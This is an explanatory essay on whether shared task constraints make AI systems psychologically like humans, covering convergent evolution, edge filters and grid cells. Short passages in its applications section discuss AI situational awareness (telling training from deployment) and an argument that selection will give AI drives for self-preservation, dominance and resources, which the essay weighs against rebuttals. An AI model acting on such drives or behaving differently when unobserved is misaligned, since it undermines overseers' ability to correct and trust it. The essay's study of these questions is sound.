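# Do shared task constraints make AI systems psychologically like humans?

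## What is the argument from shared task constraints?

In convergent evolution, separate lineages evolve similar features that they did not inherit from a common ancestor. Something similar seems to happen in artificial intelligence (AI). Networks trained to recognise images have developed edge filters resembling those in the visual cortex, and networks trained to navigate have developed codes resembling those of the brain's grid cells. A natural explanation is that brains and networks faced similar problems under similar limits, and that those problems have few workable solutions.

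The argument from shared task constraints extends this explanation to psychology. A *task constraint* is anything about a problem or a system's resources that rules out some ways of solving the problem, such as the drag of water for a swimmer or a short memory for a chess player. If humans have a trait because it solves a problem under such constraints, and an AI system has to solve the same problem under the same constraints, then the system may have the trait too. Inferring that an AI system has a psychological trait from the fact that humans have it is called a *transfer inference*. People make transfer inferences all the time, mostly without any argument, but this one at least has steps that one can check.

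The strength of the argument depends on which human traits one wants to attribute to AI systems. A *representation* is the pattern of internal activity by which a brain or network encodes something, such as an edge or a place. A *bias* is a systematic lean in judgement. Motives and values concern what a system pursues. Playing chess might well require both a program and a human master to encode which squares are under attack, and a shortage of time might make both overlook the same kind of long combination. But people play chess for money, for company or out of vanity, and good moves are compatible with all of these motives. So evidence that an AI system shares human representations is not yet evidence about its biases, and still less about its values.

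### How engineers train AI systems

Most current AI systems are *neural networks*, programs made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. In the earliest version, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts devised in the 1940s, a unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength (the "weight") of its connection, adds up the results, and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. In modern networks, training sets the weights. Engineers choose a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network is doing at its task. A procedure called *gradient descent* then repeatedly works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss and makes those changes. Engineers can also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the system acts, receives a reward that depends on the result, and is trained to make rewarded actions more likely.

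The language models behind chatbots are trained in two stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In *post-training*, further examples and reinforcement learning shape the text-predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. All these procedures exert *optimisation pressure*, meaning that they favour some solutions over others, much as natural selection favours some organisms over others. The argument doesn't require evolution and gradient descent to be any more alike than this.

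### Descent, convergence and copying

Sharks and dolphins look alike, although the dolphin's ancestors walked on land. Both animals have to move fast through water without wasting energy, and hydrodynamics allows few body shapes that do this well. Biologists call this kind of resemblance *homoplasy*. In *Comparative Thinking in Biology*, the philosopher Adrian Currie explains that homoplasy occurs when two lineages have similar traits that their common ancestor lacked. Resemblance due to common descent is called *homology*. For example, kiwis, penguins and hummingbirds all inherited wings from a winged ancestor, though they use them for quite different things or hardly at all.

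Each relation supports its own kind of inference. A palaeontologist who knows that a fossil is a cat can infer that it had a cat's teeth even if the skull is missing, because cats inherit their teeth from shared ancestors. Currie calls this a phylogenetic inference. A convergent inference starts from a match between a trait and an environment in one lineage and extends it to another lineage in a similar environment. AI systems share no ancestry with humans, so we cannot use phylogenetic inference to draw conclusions about them from human psychology.

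A third source of resemblance, which hardly arises for sharks and dolphins, is *copying*, in which one system resembles another because it was trained on the other's outputs. Language models learn from human text, so a model may apologise or boast simply because people do so in writing. Copying has to be distinguished from *independent convergence*, in which two systems separately reach the same solution to a shared problem. Engineers make the distinction harder to draw by borrowing from brains. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, attribute the similarities between brains and AI partly to convergence and partly to designers who used simplified pictures of the nervous system as their model. For example, early designers of vision networks built in a hierarchy of layers like the one in the visual system, so we learn nothing new about vision from finding that the finished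 network processes images hierarchically.

### The premises and their critics

The argument runs as follows:

1. A human trait solves a certain problem under certain constraints.
2. Engineers optimise an AI system for the same problem under the same constraints.
3. Few solutions to that problem exist under those constraints.
4. Therefore, the AI system probably has the trait.

The conclusion does not follow yet. For one thing, "few" has to mean very few, or else the few solutions must all involve the trait; with three equally likely solutions, only one of them human, the system probably lacks it. For another, a solution can exist and be out of reach. Cats kill by clamping the throat of their prey, and a gap between their front teeth and their molars makes room for the windpipe. Marsupial predators have evolved dog-like skulls at least four times, Currie reports, but no known marsupial has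 evolved a cat-like one. One hypothesis is that marsupial molars all erupt from a single point on each side of the jaw, which leaves less scope for specialised teeth. The argument therefore needs a further premise:

(R) The system's training can reach the solution that humans have.

In *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, Powell and Mariscal (2015) find that the use of convergence in biology rests on much the same assumptions: that certain design problems are pervasive, that they have few solutions, and that selection can reach these solutions despite each lineage's inherited constraints. They examine the claim that evolution would repeat itself if it started again, which Stephen Jay Gould denied, but claims about artificial minds face similar difficulties.

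Premise 1 fails if the human trait is not a solution to anything. Gould and Richard Lewontin charged in 1979 that biologists were explaining traits as adaptations while ignoring rival explanations, such as constraints on how bodies develop. Currie's discussion of the charge focuses on the difference between a trait's function and its history, since a trait can do a job well without having spread for that reason. If early cats had the gap in their teeth but killed in some other way, the throat-clamp explanation would be false, however useful the gap is now. Likewise, finding a use for human overconfidence would not show that it arose to solve a problem, let alone one that an AI system shares.

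People who stress how differently brains and computers work are disputing premise 2. In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) point out that the human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its resting energy. They expect this high energy demand to favour sparse signalling, whereas a network with plenty of computing power can use dense activity. An AI system may therefore face the same problem as humans but not share all the constraints that shaped the human solution.

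The contravariance principle, which claims that harder tasks have fewer and more similar solutions, gives premise 3 some support. But premise 3 is also the easiest premise to make true by describing traits loosely. Carrion beetles and hyenas have converged if the trait is "eats carrion", but they have very little else in common. Changing the level of detail changes how much convergence one finds, which Currie calls the grain problem. Powell and Mariscal illustrate it with increasingly general traits, from blubber to insulation to keeping a viable internal temperature. The vaguer the trait, the more reliably evolution will produce it, and the less anyone learns from the prediction. We can safely predict that many robots will have something that makes them avoid damage, but evidence for that prediction is not evidence that they will feel fear.

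Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, raise a version of this worry about animal psychology itself. Researchers look for planning, self-control and reasoning in other species because these are the categories of human psychology. They then describe crows as "feathered apes", but nobody asks whether humans are like crows. Barton and Barrett think cognition is closely tied to an animal's senses and movements, so we should expect animals with very different bodies to have different minds. Solé and Seoane read the animal evidence as more favourable to convergence. Bird and mammal brains have evolved separately for some 340 million years and have plainly different structures, yet both groups learn by association and make decisions in similar ways. The disagreement is again partly about how finely to describe cognition, since "learns by association"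 is a coarse description.

Powell's *Contingency and Convergence* examines whether patterns of convergent evolution reveal universal laws of life, including laws about minds. Powell argues that lawlike processes make many humanlike cognitive capacities common in the universe, but that the capacities behind cumulative culture are probably very rare. If that is right, an AI system's share in human culture is better explained by the text it learned from than by convergence.

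The remaining objections concern (R), which evolutionary history weakens. *Contingency*, an essay on the use of evolutionary concepts in AI safety, gives the example of trees. Trees evolved many times, but only among plants with vessels for carrying water, and such plants evolved once, so the repetition doesn't show that trees were inevitable. The shark's shape similarly depends on a backbone. Squid, which have no backbone, also hunt in open water and have a tapered body, but they look very different from dolphins. To judge whether an AI system will share a convergent trait, we need to know what the trait depends on and whether the system has that.

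Powell and Mariscal take this point into account when they weigh evidence from convergence. *Anolis* lizards have evolved the same set of forms on one Caribbean island after another, but these may not be independent replications. The lizards all started with nearly the same developmental machinery, and the repetition may reflect only that. Powell and Mariscal call such cases "Gouldian repetition" and reserve "true convergence" for the rest. They judge how much a case of convergence shows by how specific the trait is, how independent its origins are, and how widespread the conditions are under which it appears. Image-forming eyes do well on all three criteria, having evolved in groups as distant as vertebrates, molluscs and jellyfish. The full dolphin shape, which has appeared only among vertebrates, does worse.

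By this standard, the lack of common ancestry between humans and AI weakens a prediction of resemblance made before anyone has looked inside an AI system. *The Role of Analogy in Adaptive Explanation*, Currie's thesis, recommends projecting adaptive explanations only between closely related lineages, unless other kinds of evidence or many separate instances support them. AI has no close relatives among animals, so the prediction needs one of these other forms of support. But if someone finds a detailed resemblance, the lack of common ancestry makes it more impressive, because shared developmental machinery can't explain it. This holds only if copying and borrowed design don't explain it either.

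Currie nevertheless thinks convergence is indispensable. *Convergence as Evidence* (Currie 2013) gives it a central role in confirming hypotheses about adaptation. In the later book, Currie says that one match between trait and environment gives weak support for expecting the trait elsewhere. That support extends only to the trait in question, so a lineage that shares one human trait need not share the others. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, likewise want scientists to use evolutionary and ecological evidence alongside behavioural evidence, rather than in place of it, when attributing complex cognition to animals.

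### An illustrative calculation

The numbers that follow are invented, and only show how the pieces fit together. Let *q* be the probability that shared constraints force the trait on the AI system, and let *b* be the base rate at which the trait turns up when nothing forces it. With probability *q* the system certainly has the trait. With probability 1 − *q* it has the trait only at the base rate. So

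P(trait) = *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Let *b* be 0.1. If *q* is 0.9, the probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. If *q* is 0.05, the probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, so the argument raises the estimate by only 4.5 percentage points.

People can easily set *q* too high because it depends on all the premises at once. Someone who gives premises 1 to 3 and (R) a probability of 0.8 each, and treats them as independent, should put *q* at about 0.41. The probability that the system has the trait is then only 0.47, even though each premise is likely.

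Copying weakens the evidence for the argument's premises without refuting them. Let *b* be the probability that a model trained on human text would show the trait even if constraints did not produce it. If *b* is 0.9, the model shows the trait with probability 0.99 under the high *q* and 0.905 under the low *q*, so observing the trait provides almost no evidence about whether constraints produced it. If *b* were 0.1, the same observation would be about six times as likely under the high *q* as under the low *q*.

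### Applications to AI

*Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar, 2023), a forum essay, gives the fullest statement of the biological analogy. It imagines alien scientists who know nothing of our physics but have models of sharks and dolphins, and who could work out something about water from the resemblance. The essay suggests that people who study advanced AI are in a similar position, and might use convergence among animals to find selection pressures deep enough to act on AI systems too. Its candidates for convergent properties are multicellularity, agency, intelligence and, as a highly speculative case, sentience. The essay acknowledges that biology is very different from AI. It also points out that much research on alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want) already assumes that certain properties are convergent, and that the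 conditions for convergence may not hold for advanced AI.

*Contingency* applies the same caution to situational awareness, a model's ability to tell training from real use and to reason about itself. Systems might converge on this ability only if they learn from the consequences of their own actions. If so, a forecast of situational awareness depends on how developers train the system, which they could change.

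*Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories* compares the internal activity of more than 600 language and vision models with human brain activity, and treats the similarity as a form of convergent evolution. That label is premature for the language models, because they learned from human text. Dittrich and Kinne attribute the likeness between brains and networks to a shared pressure towards efficient compression, but they acknowledge that similar images, tasks and architecture might be enough to explain it. They propose holding data and architecture fixed, varying the changes of environment that a network encounters in training, and testing whether its likeness to the brain varies too. The argument from shared task constraints is compatible with an explanation based on similar images and tasks, but similar architecture is a problem for it where engineers took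 that architecture from the brain.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, extends the argument from representations towards values. Its conditions for convergence are close to the premises above: similar data, pressures and aims, and a limited range of solutions. Yet this convergence is fragile. An image classifier that agrees with people about ordinary photographs of apples will call an apple a toaster after changes that people barely notice. Classifiers that must give consistent answers at several image resolutions make far more humanlike mistakes, so the concept's resemblance to the human one depended on a detail of design. The essay raises the possibility that a language model's concept of goodness might likewise match the human one in ordinary cases but differ from it under strong optimisation. Its author says they do not know whether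 this is so.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection, which will give them the drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources that are typical of evolved creatures. *The Selfish Machine* disputes the comparison between AI development and natural selection, because an evolutionary process becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it, and people direct the development of AI. This is a good objection to premise 2, but it does not cover the case in which developers, for their own reasons, reward the behaviour that natural selection would have favoured.

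## Why do edge filters appear both in visual cortex and in trained networks?

Edge filters are a good first case for the argument from shared task constraints because researchers can examine them directly in both brains and networks. In *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining spots and slits of light into the cats' eyes. One cell fired strongly in response to a narrow vertical slit, but not to the same slit turned horizontal or to a large round spot. The cell's *receptive field*, the area of the retina where light can change its firing, explained these responses. Light in a vertical strip through the middle of the field excited the cell, and light on either side inhibited it. The vertical slit fell only on the excitatory strip, while the horizontal slit covered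 a little of that strip and a good deal of the inhibitory areas beside it.

Such cells turned out to be common. In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of 303 cells as "simple", meaning that their fields had distinct exciting and inhibiting regions, side by side with straight boundaries. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Some simple cells had just two regions and responded best to an edge between light and dark that ran exactly along the boundary. Cells in the retina and in the relay station between eye and cortex have round fields, so the preference for an orientation first appears in the cortex.

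### The Gabor function

The most common mathematical model of a simple cell is the *Gabor function*, although Lindeberg (2025), in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor*, prefers a rival model built from derivatives of the bell curve. In its real-valued form, with the notation of Alekseev and Bobe's *GaborNet* (2019), it is

*g*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x*′² + *y*′²) / 2σ²) · cos(ω*x*′ + ψ),

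where *x*′ = *x* cos θ + *y* sin θ and *y*′ = −*x* sin θ + *y* cos θ.

The first factor is a bell-shaped bump of width σ, which makes the filter fade out away from its centre. The second is a wave of alternating positive (exciting) and negative (inhibiting) stripes. The angle θ rotates the whole pattern, since *x*′ and *y*′ are *x* and *y* measured along rotated axes. The frequency ω sets how closely the stripes are packed, and the phase ψ shifts them relative to the bump. At ψ = 0, a positive stripe lies in the middle with a negative one on each side, as in the cat's cell above. At ψ = 90 degrees, a positive and a negative stripe meet at the centre, and the filter responds best to an edge.

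The response to an image is the sum, over all points, of the brightness at each point times the value of *g* there. Suppose θ and ψ are both 0, so the stripes are vertical. A thin vertical line of light through the centre then lies entirely where *g* is positive. A horizontal line crosses positive and negative stripes, which largely cancel, so the response to it is only exp(−ω²σ²/2) times as large, or about 14 per cent if ωσ = 2.

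### Sparse coding

Why would a brain have cells like this? One proposal is that they describe natural scenes economically. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested it with a program that had no objects to recognise and no data from brains. The program described each small patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns,

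*I*(*x*, *y*) ≈ Σᵢ *a*ᵢφᵢ(*x*, *y*).

The patterns φᵢ are the same for every patch, while the weights *a*ᵢ differ from patch to patch. Apart from a constant that scales the weights, the program had to minimise

*E* = Σ [*I*(*x*, *y*) − Σᵢ *a*ᵢφᵢ(*x*, *y*)]² + λ Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all the pixels of the patch. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and its description. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ determines how much it counts. One of the penalties that Olshausen and Field tried was *S*(*a*) = log(1 + *a*²), which makes a few large weights cheaper than many small ones. Two weights of 1 cost 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A single weight of √2 has the same sum of squares and costs log 3, or about 1.10. For each patch, the program found the best weights for its current patterns. It then adjusted the patterns by gradient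 descent, to lower the average cost over many patches.

Olshausen and Field ran the program on 16-by-16-pixel pieces of ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. The 192 patterns started out random. After about 400,000 presentations, the vast majority had become small striped patches, each with its own position, orientation and scale. They were about 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the receptive fields of simple cells.

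The orientation comes from the edges in natural scenes. A short oriented stripe covers a stretch of edge with one weight. If the program used single pixels instead, it would need a separate weight for every pixel along the edge. If it used stripes that ran across the whole patch, it would need extra stripes to cancel them wherever the edge was absent. Consistent with this explanation, the program learned single pixels when Olshausen and Field gave it artificial images made of scattered pixels, and it learned gratings from images made of gratings.

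An economical code alone is not enough to produce edge filters, however. Principal components analysis also finds an efficient set of patterns, those that account for most of the variation among patches, but it uses only how pairs of pixels vary together. Its patterns spread over the whole patch, and most of them resemble no known receptive field. It gives the same patterns for scrambled images that keep the strength of each frequency but contain no edges. The sparsity penalty makes the program sensitive to structure that pairwise statistics miss. Still, Olshausen and Field claim to explain only the spatial layout of simple cells' receptive fields, and leave open why some of these cells respond to one direction of movement and how cells at later stages work.

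### AlexNet's first layer

Sixteen years later, similar filters appeared in a network that had no sparsity penalty on its activity and was not trained to reconstruct images. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained the network now known as AlexNet to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet is *convolutional*, meaning that it applies the same small filters at many positions across the image. Its 96 first-layer filters, each 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, began as random numbers. Training on the labels turned many of them into striped filters selective for orientation and frequency, and others into blobs of colour.

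Convolutional networks learn Gabor-like filters in many settings, as Guth and Ménard note in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024). But not every network with such filters is evidence of convergence. Alekseev and Bobe set the first layer of their network to a bank of Gabor filters before training, partly because AlexNet had learned similar ones.

### Task, architecture or image statistics?

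A network's first-layer filters can reflect the structure of its training images even when the task is meaningless. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) gave every training image a random label, so the networks could only memorise. They proved that, for normally distributed inputs, the first-layer weights still align with the images, in that the patterns along which the filters vary are the principal components of the data. The starting weights and the training procedure favour no direction, so any special directions in the trained weights must come from the images. In experiments on photographs, the same alignment appeared with both random and real labels. This casts doubt on the idea that AlexNet has edge filters because edges help it to recognise objects, which would fit premise 3 of the argument, that few solutions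 exist.

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how sensitive a first layer is to each principal component of small image patches. For photographs, this amounts roughly to its sensitivity to coarse, medium and fine detail. The sensitivities of networks trained on real and on random labels correlated at 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the dataset. Those of two different architectures correlated at 0.80 to 0.92. For a simplified network, Chowers and Weiss derived the sensitivity *e*ᵢ to component *i* after *t* training steps of size η:

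*e*ᵢ ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)*ᵗ*| / λᵢ.

Here λᵢ is the strength of component *i* in the images, and the formula does not include the labels. The right-hand side is approximately η*t*λᵢ for weak components, so sensitivity rises with strength, and approximately 1/λᵢ for strong ones, so sensitivity falls. Sensitivity peaks in between, at medium detail, where human vision is also most sensitive. With a suitable choice of *t*, the formula correlated at about 0.9 or better with the sensitivities of real networks.

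Chowers and Weiss also froze the first layer at its random starting values and trained only the rest. Deep networks performed almost as well as before because their later layers compensated. Many different first layers therefore work for labelling images, so premise 3 is false for this task, at least for the first layer. The networks still converge because gradient descent on natural images leads to one kind of solution. Chowers and Weiss point out that there is no evident reason why a different search procedure, such as an evolutionary one, would reach the same kind.

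The task can affect the filters if the labels depend on simple properties of the patches. When Chowers and Weiss relabelled images by how much of one component they contained, the correlation between the real-label and random-label networks dropped to around 0. Ordinary labels such as "dog" or "truck" barely affect the filters because they have almost no correlation with any single component.

However, neither study shows that training on random labels produces AlexNet's striped filters. Both concern pairwise statistics, which Olshausen and Field found insufficient to produce edge filters. Chowers and Weiss's measure would not distinguish a set of edge filters from certain scrambled mixtures of them, and Maennel and colleagues report that the alignment is not obvious in individual filters. The random-label results are therefore good evidence that images determine which scales of detail a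 first layer favours, but weaker evidence about the stripes. Better evidence about the stripes comes from the sparse-coding program, whose only task was to describe images economically.

Architecture affects how the filters are arranged. AlexNet's designers split it between two processors with limited connections, and in every run the filters on one were largely insensitive to colour while those on the other were largely specific to it. In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021), adding a filtering layer at the front of a network left the next layer with only oriented filters, instead of both oriented and round ones. A narrow bottleneck after an artificial retina can also change which filters appear at which stage. Convolution makes filters local by design but does not determine their orientation.

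Brains and networks may even have developed edge filters under different pressures. Energy costs may favour sparse signalling in brains, but AlexNet's training included no similar cost. Both clearly received the same kind of image, however.

### Convergence beyond the first layer

The explanation for edge filters in the first layer may not apply to later layers, which represent more complex things such as objects. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) looked for convergence at every depth. They compared networks that differed in starting weights, architecture or task, such as labelling objects or solving jigsaw puzzles made from images. They split each layer's activity into principal components, which they call dimensions, and obtained over 200,000 in total. They scored each dimension for universality, which is how well the activity of other networks predicts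 it when all of them process the same images. They also scored it for brain similarity, which is how well brain scans of eight people looking at those images predict it.

Most dimensions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. The few that appeared in nearly all the networks were also the most brainlike, and hardly any brainlike dimensions were confined to a few networks. Chen and Bonner then kept only the ten, or even five, most universal dimensions of each network and compared which images the network and the brain represented as similar. These dimensions matched the brain about as well as the whole network did, and on average slightly better.

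This is striking evidence of convergence, but only on a few dimensions. If a network can lose almost all its dimensions without a worse score, a good score gives no information about the ones it lost. Some of the agreement also isn't learned. Untrained networks share dimensions because the same images pass through random filters, but those dimensions mostly reflect broad gradients of light and are much less brainlike. In the late layers of trained networks, the universal dimensions group images by content, such as people, animals, food and sports.

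In May 2026 Mahner, Lam and colleagues extended the comparison to 162 vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They measured how similarly each model represents every pair of 22,248 pictures of objects, and reduced these similarities to 50 dimensions per model, 8,100 in all. They then matched each dimension with its counterparts in all the other models and averaged the agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model agreed only to about 0.84, so the highest score was 64 per cent of the achievable maximum.

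To find out what the dimensions encode, Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 pictures that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions. Raters found 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions uninterpretable, but only 4 per cent of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions represented a kind of object, sometimes together with a certain look. But the dimensions specific to one model accounted for as much of that model's similarity structure as the universal ones did. Researchers who study only the dimensions people can interpret will therefore overestimate how alike the models are.

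Architecture, size, accuracy and quantity of training data did not explain why some models had more universal dimensions than others, and neither, in general, did the training objective. Some of these comparisons involved only nine or ten models, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Among networks with the same architecture and training images, those trained to classify objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. A model trained only on faces scored about half as high as similar models trained on varied objects. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of the visual system (a correlation of 0.74), and at predicting which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). The advantage for individual choices was modest. The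 more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted 42 per cent of people's choices and the other half 37 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

Some of this resemblance could be copied from people, who took the photographs and supplied the labels or captions that many of the networks learned from. But labels and captions do not seem necessary. In one comparison of models trained on the same images, those that learned from images alone had, if anything, more universal dimensions than those that learned to match images with captions.

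Van Bree (2024), in *When neural network representations converge*, considers two explanations for why the deeper layers converge. The shared dimensions may reflect features that tend to occur together in the training images, or they may reflect what any system needs to do the task efficiently. Van Bree finds the second more exciting and observes that brains do not learn from datasets like ImageNet, which was used to train AlexNet. This is a weak objection to the first explanation, because brains and datasets both sample a world of solid objects under ordinary light. Chen and Bonner found some shared dimensions even among networks trained on quite different sets of images, though they call that analysis preliminary. They leave open whether efficient coding can explain the deeper layers as well as the first. There are also theorems on why such features recur, and evidence that some later vision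 models have diverged from primate vision.

### From filters to motives

Edge filters show that similar input can be enough to make two systems alike in perception, even if the task contributes almost nothing. That is encouraging for predicting how an AI system will represent its surroundings, but little help in predicting what it will pursue. If a first layer develops the same sensitivities whether the network is trained to recognise dogs or to memorise nonsense, we cannot infer from those sensitivities which task it was trained on. We can infer even less about its motives, which presumably depend on what training rewards.

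The deeper dimensions depend somewhat on the task, but they too encode what is in a picture. A network can group pictures of food together without feeling hunger. Perhaps a system can want only what it can represent, in which case shared concepts would make shared motives possible, along with a great many others. To extend the argument from perception to motives, one would have to find a regularity that both humans and AI systems encounter and that leads to the same aims across a wide range of tasks, as natural images lead to edge filters. Rewards are the obvious place to look, but engineers can choose an AI system's rewards much more freely than they can choose whether photographs contain edges.

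## Does learning to navigate produce grid cells?

Edge filters depend more on the images a network receives than on its task. Grid cells looked like better evidence for the argument from shared task constraints, because the task itself seemed to explain why brains and networks both have them. An animal in the dark can estimate its position by adding up its movements, which is called *path integration*. If brains use grid cells for path integration, and networks trained to do it also develop grid cells, the problem may have few solutions.

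A *grid cell* fires whenever an animal is at one of many places arranged in a hexagonal lattice, like the corners of equilateral triangles laid edge to edge across the floor. Neuroscientists discovered these cells in 2005 in the medial entorhinal cortex of rats. This region exchanges signals with the hippocampus, whose *place cells* each fire in one or a few places. A rat's grid cells fall into a handful of groups called *modules*, each with its own lattice spacing and orientation. Within a module, the cells' lattices differ only by a shift, so together the cells cover the whole floor. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews attempts to explain why brains use this arrangement.

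### Why shifted copies make updating easy

Let *g*(*x*) be the pattern of activity that encodes position *x*. When the animal takes a step Δ*x*, its brain has to replace this pattern with the one for the new position. Path integration therefore needs an update rule *f* such that

*g*(*x* + Δ*x*) = *f*(*g*(*x*), Δ*x*).

The rule has only the current activity and the step to work with, and it has to give the right answer everywhere.

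If a circular track has 15 positions, numbered 0 to 14, and each has its own place cell, a step forward simply activates the next cell. But this takes 15 cells, and *N* such cells can encode at most *N* positions.

Combinations of cells can encode many more positions, up to 2*ᴺ* if each cell is either on or off. But if each cell fires at several random positions, one active cell no longer determines which cell should fire next, because the cells that fire at adjacent positions differ from one part of the track to another. The brain would have to learn separately which cells should follow each combination, and what it learned in one place would be useless in another.

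Modules solve this problem. One module could have three cells, numbered 0 to 2, each firing every three positions along the track, and another could have five cells, numbered 0 to 4, each firing every five. Position 7 then activates cell 1 in the first module and cell 2 in the second. A step forward to position 8 moves the activity on by one cell in each module, to cells 2 and 3. The same rule works all the way round the track because the cells in a module are shifted copies of one another. These eight cells distinguish 15 positions. A third module of seven cells would bring the total to 15 cells, enough for 105 positions.

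Because the lattices in a module are shifted copies of one another, two positions a full period apart produce the same activity in every cell of the module. Rotating or rescaling some of the lattices would encode position better. Dorrell and Whittington therefore regard the shifted copies as a sign that grid cells serve path integration. They also cite an experiment on mice in which removing a type of receptor disrupted grid cells but not other spatial cells, and impaired path integration.

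### The first trained networks

The networks in this debate are *recurrent*, meaning that their units feed back into one another, so the network's state carries over from one moment to the next. In 2018 Cueva and Wei trained such networks to navigate in simulated arenas, with the agent's velocity as input. Some units developed grid-like firing patterns, while others fired near borders or in bands. Andrea Banino and colleagues reported the same year that grid-like patterns emerge in "a generic network trained to path integrate". The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain* quoted Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering grid cells, as finding it striking that a computer model had arrived at the pattern known from biology.

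Neither result matched the brain very well. Cueva and Wei's grids were often square. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found that Banino and colleagues' units were no more hexagonal than smoothed random noise. When the simulated animal walked past where a wall had been removed, the activity of Banino and colleagues' network usually stayed as it was at the boundary.

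Sorscher and colleagues then worked out when hexagonal grids should appear. They trained three different architectures on simulated place cells and varied the shape of the place cells' firing. When each place cell had a broad bump of activity, all three architectures learned square grids. When a ring of inhibition surrounded the bump, they learned irregular patterns. Hexagonal grids appeared when the place cells had this surround and a constraint also kept the network units' activity (or, in one architecture, their connections) from going negative.

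The explanation is that the place cells favour waves of a certain frequency. A common model of a bump with a surround is a narrow bell curve minus a wider one, with heights α_E and α_I and widths σ_E and σ_I. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, who are the main critics of this line of work, set out the mathematics in one dimension. The strength of the wave of frequency *k* in such a curve is proportional to

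α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E²*k*²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I²*k*²/2).

Without the surround (α_I = 0), the strength is greatest at *k* = 0, which is no wave at all. If the surround is strong and wide enough, the peak moves to a frequency *k*\* above zero, where

*k*\*² = 2 ln(α_I σ_I³ / α_E σ_E³) / (σ_I² − σ_E²).

A network that has to reproduce these place cells with little activity does best by using waves near this frequency. In two dimensions the waves can run in any direction, and arbitrary mixtures of them produce the irregular patterns.

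Nonnegative activity favours a mixture of three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which makes a hexagonal grid, partly because this pattern has high peaks and shallow troughs. The sum of three waves of height 1 rises to 3 but falls only to −1.5, whereas two perpendicular waves, which make a square grid, range from 2 to −2. When the patterns are rescaled to have the same variance, the hexagonal one dips about 1.2 below zero and the square one 2. A unit that cannot have negative activity therefore loses less of the hexagonal pattern.

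### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how often networks trained on path integration develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 recurrent networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, the training procedure and how the network had to report its position. They counted a network as having solved the task if its average error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit passed a threshold for hexagonal symmetry. Most of the networks solved the task, but fewer than 10 per cent had a possible grid unit, although the researchers had concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

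Whether networks learned grids depended on what they were trained to output. Networks trained to output coordinates, or place cells with plain bell-shaped bumps, did not learn them. When the bumps had a surround, only one variant of it produced grids often, and its results still depended on the random seed and other settings. The published descriptions gave a simpler formula than the code used, and that formula produced no grids. Among 1,086 networks with other surrounds that the theory allowed, one did as well as the favoured variant, but it failed in two reruns with different random seeds.

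This matters because real place cells appear not to have the right surround. Their firing fields also vary in width, and many of the cells fire in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave their simulated place cells this variety, the networks estimated position just as accurately, but the grids disappeared. The theory also assumes that the similarity between the codes for two places depends only on the displacement between them. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) examined 320 sessions of recordings from animals' place cells and concluded that real place cells are unlikely to satisfy this assumption.

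Even the successful networks each developed a single lattice spacing rather than several modules. The spacing grew with the width the programmer chose for the place cells, as the formula for *k*\* implies, since doubling both widths halves the frequency. Because the spacing depends on the programmer's choice, it is not a prediction about the brain.

In their most quoted finding, Schaeffer and colleagues reported that changing that width from 12 centimetres to 11 or 13 eliminates the grids. Sorscher and colleagues replied that the theory already contained the critics' results, but they disputed this one and showed grids across the range from 11 to 13 centimetres. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) describes and answers that reply. Schaeffer's group had used 1,024 units and Sorscher's group 4,096. When Schaeffer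 and colleagues reran their test with 4,096 units, over widths from 8 to 20 centimetres, the grids were again highly sensitive to the width.

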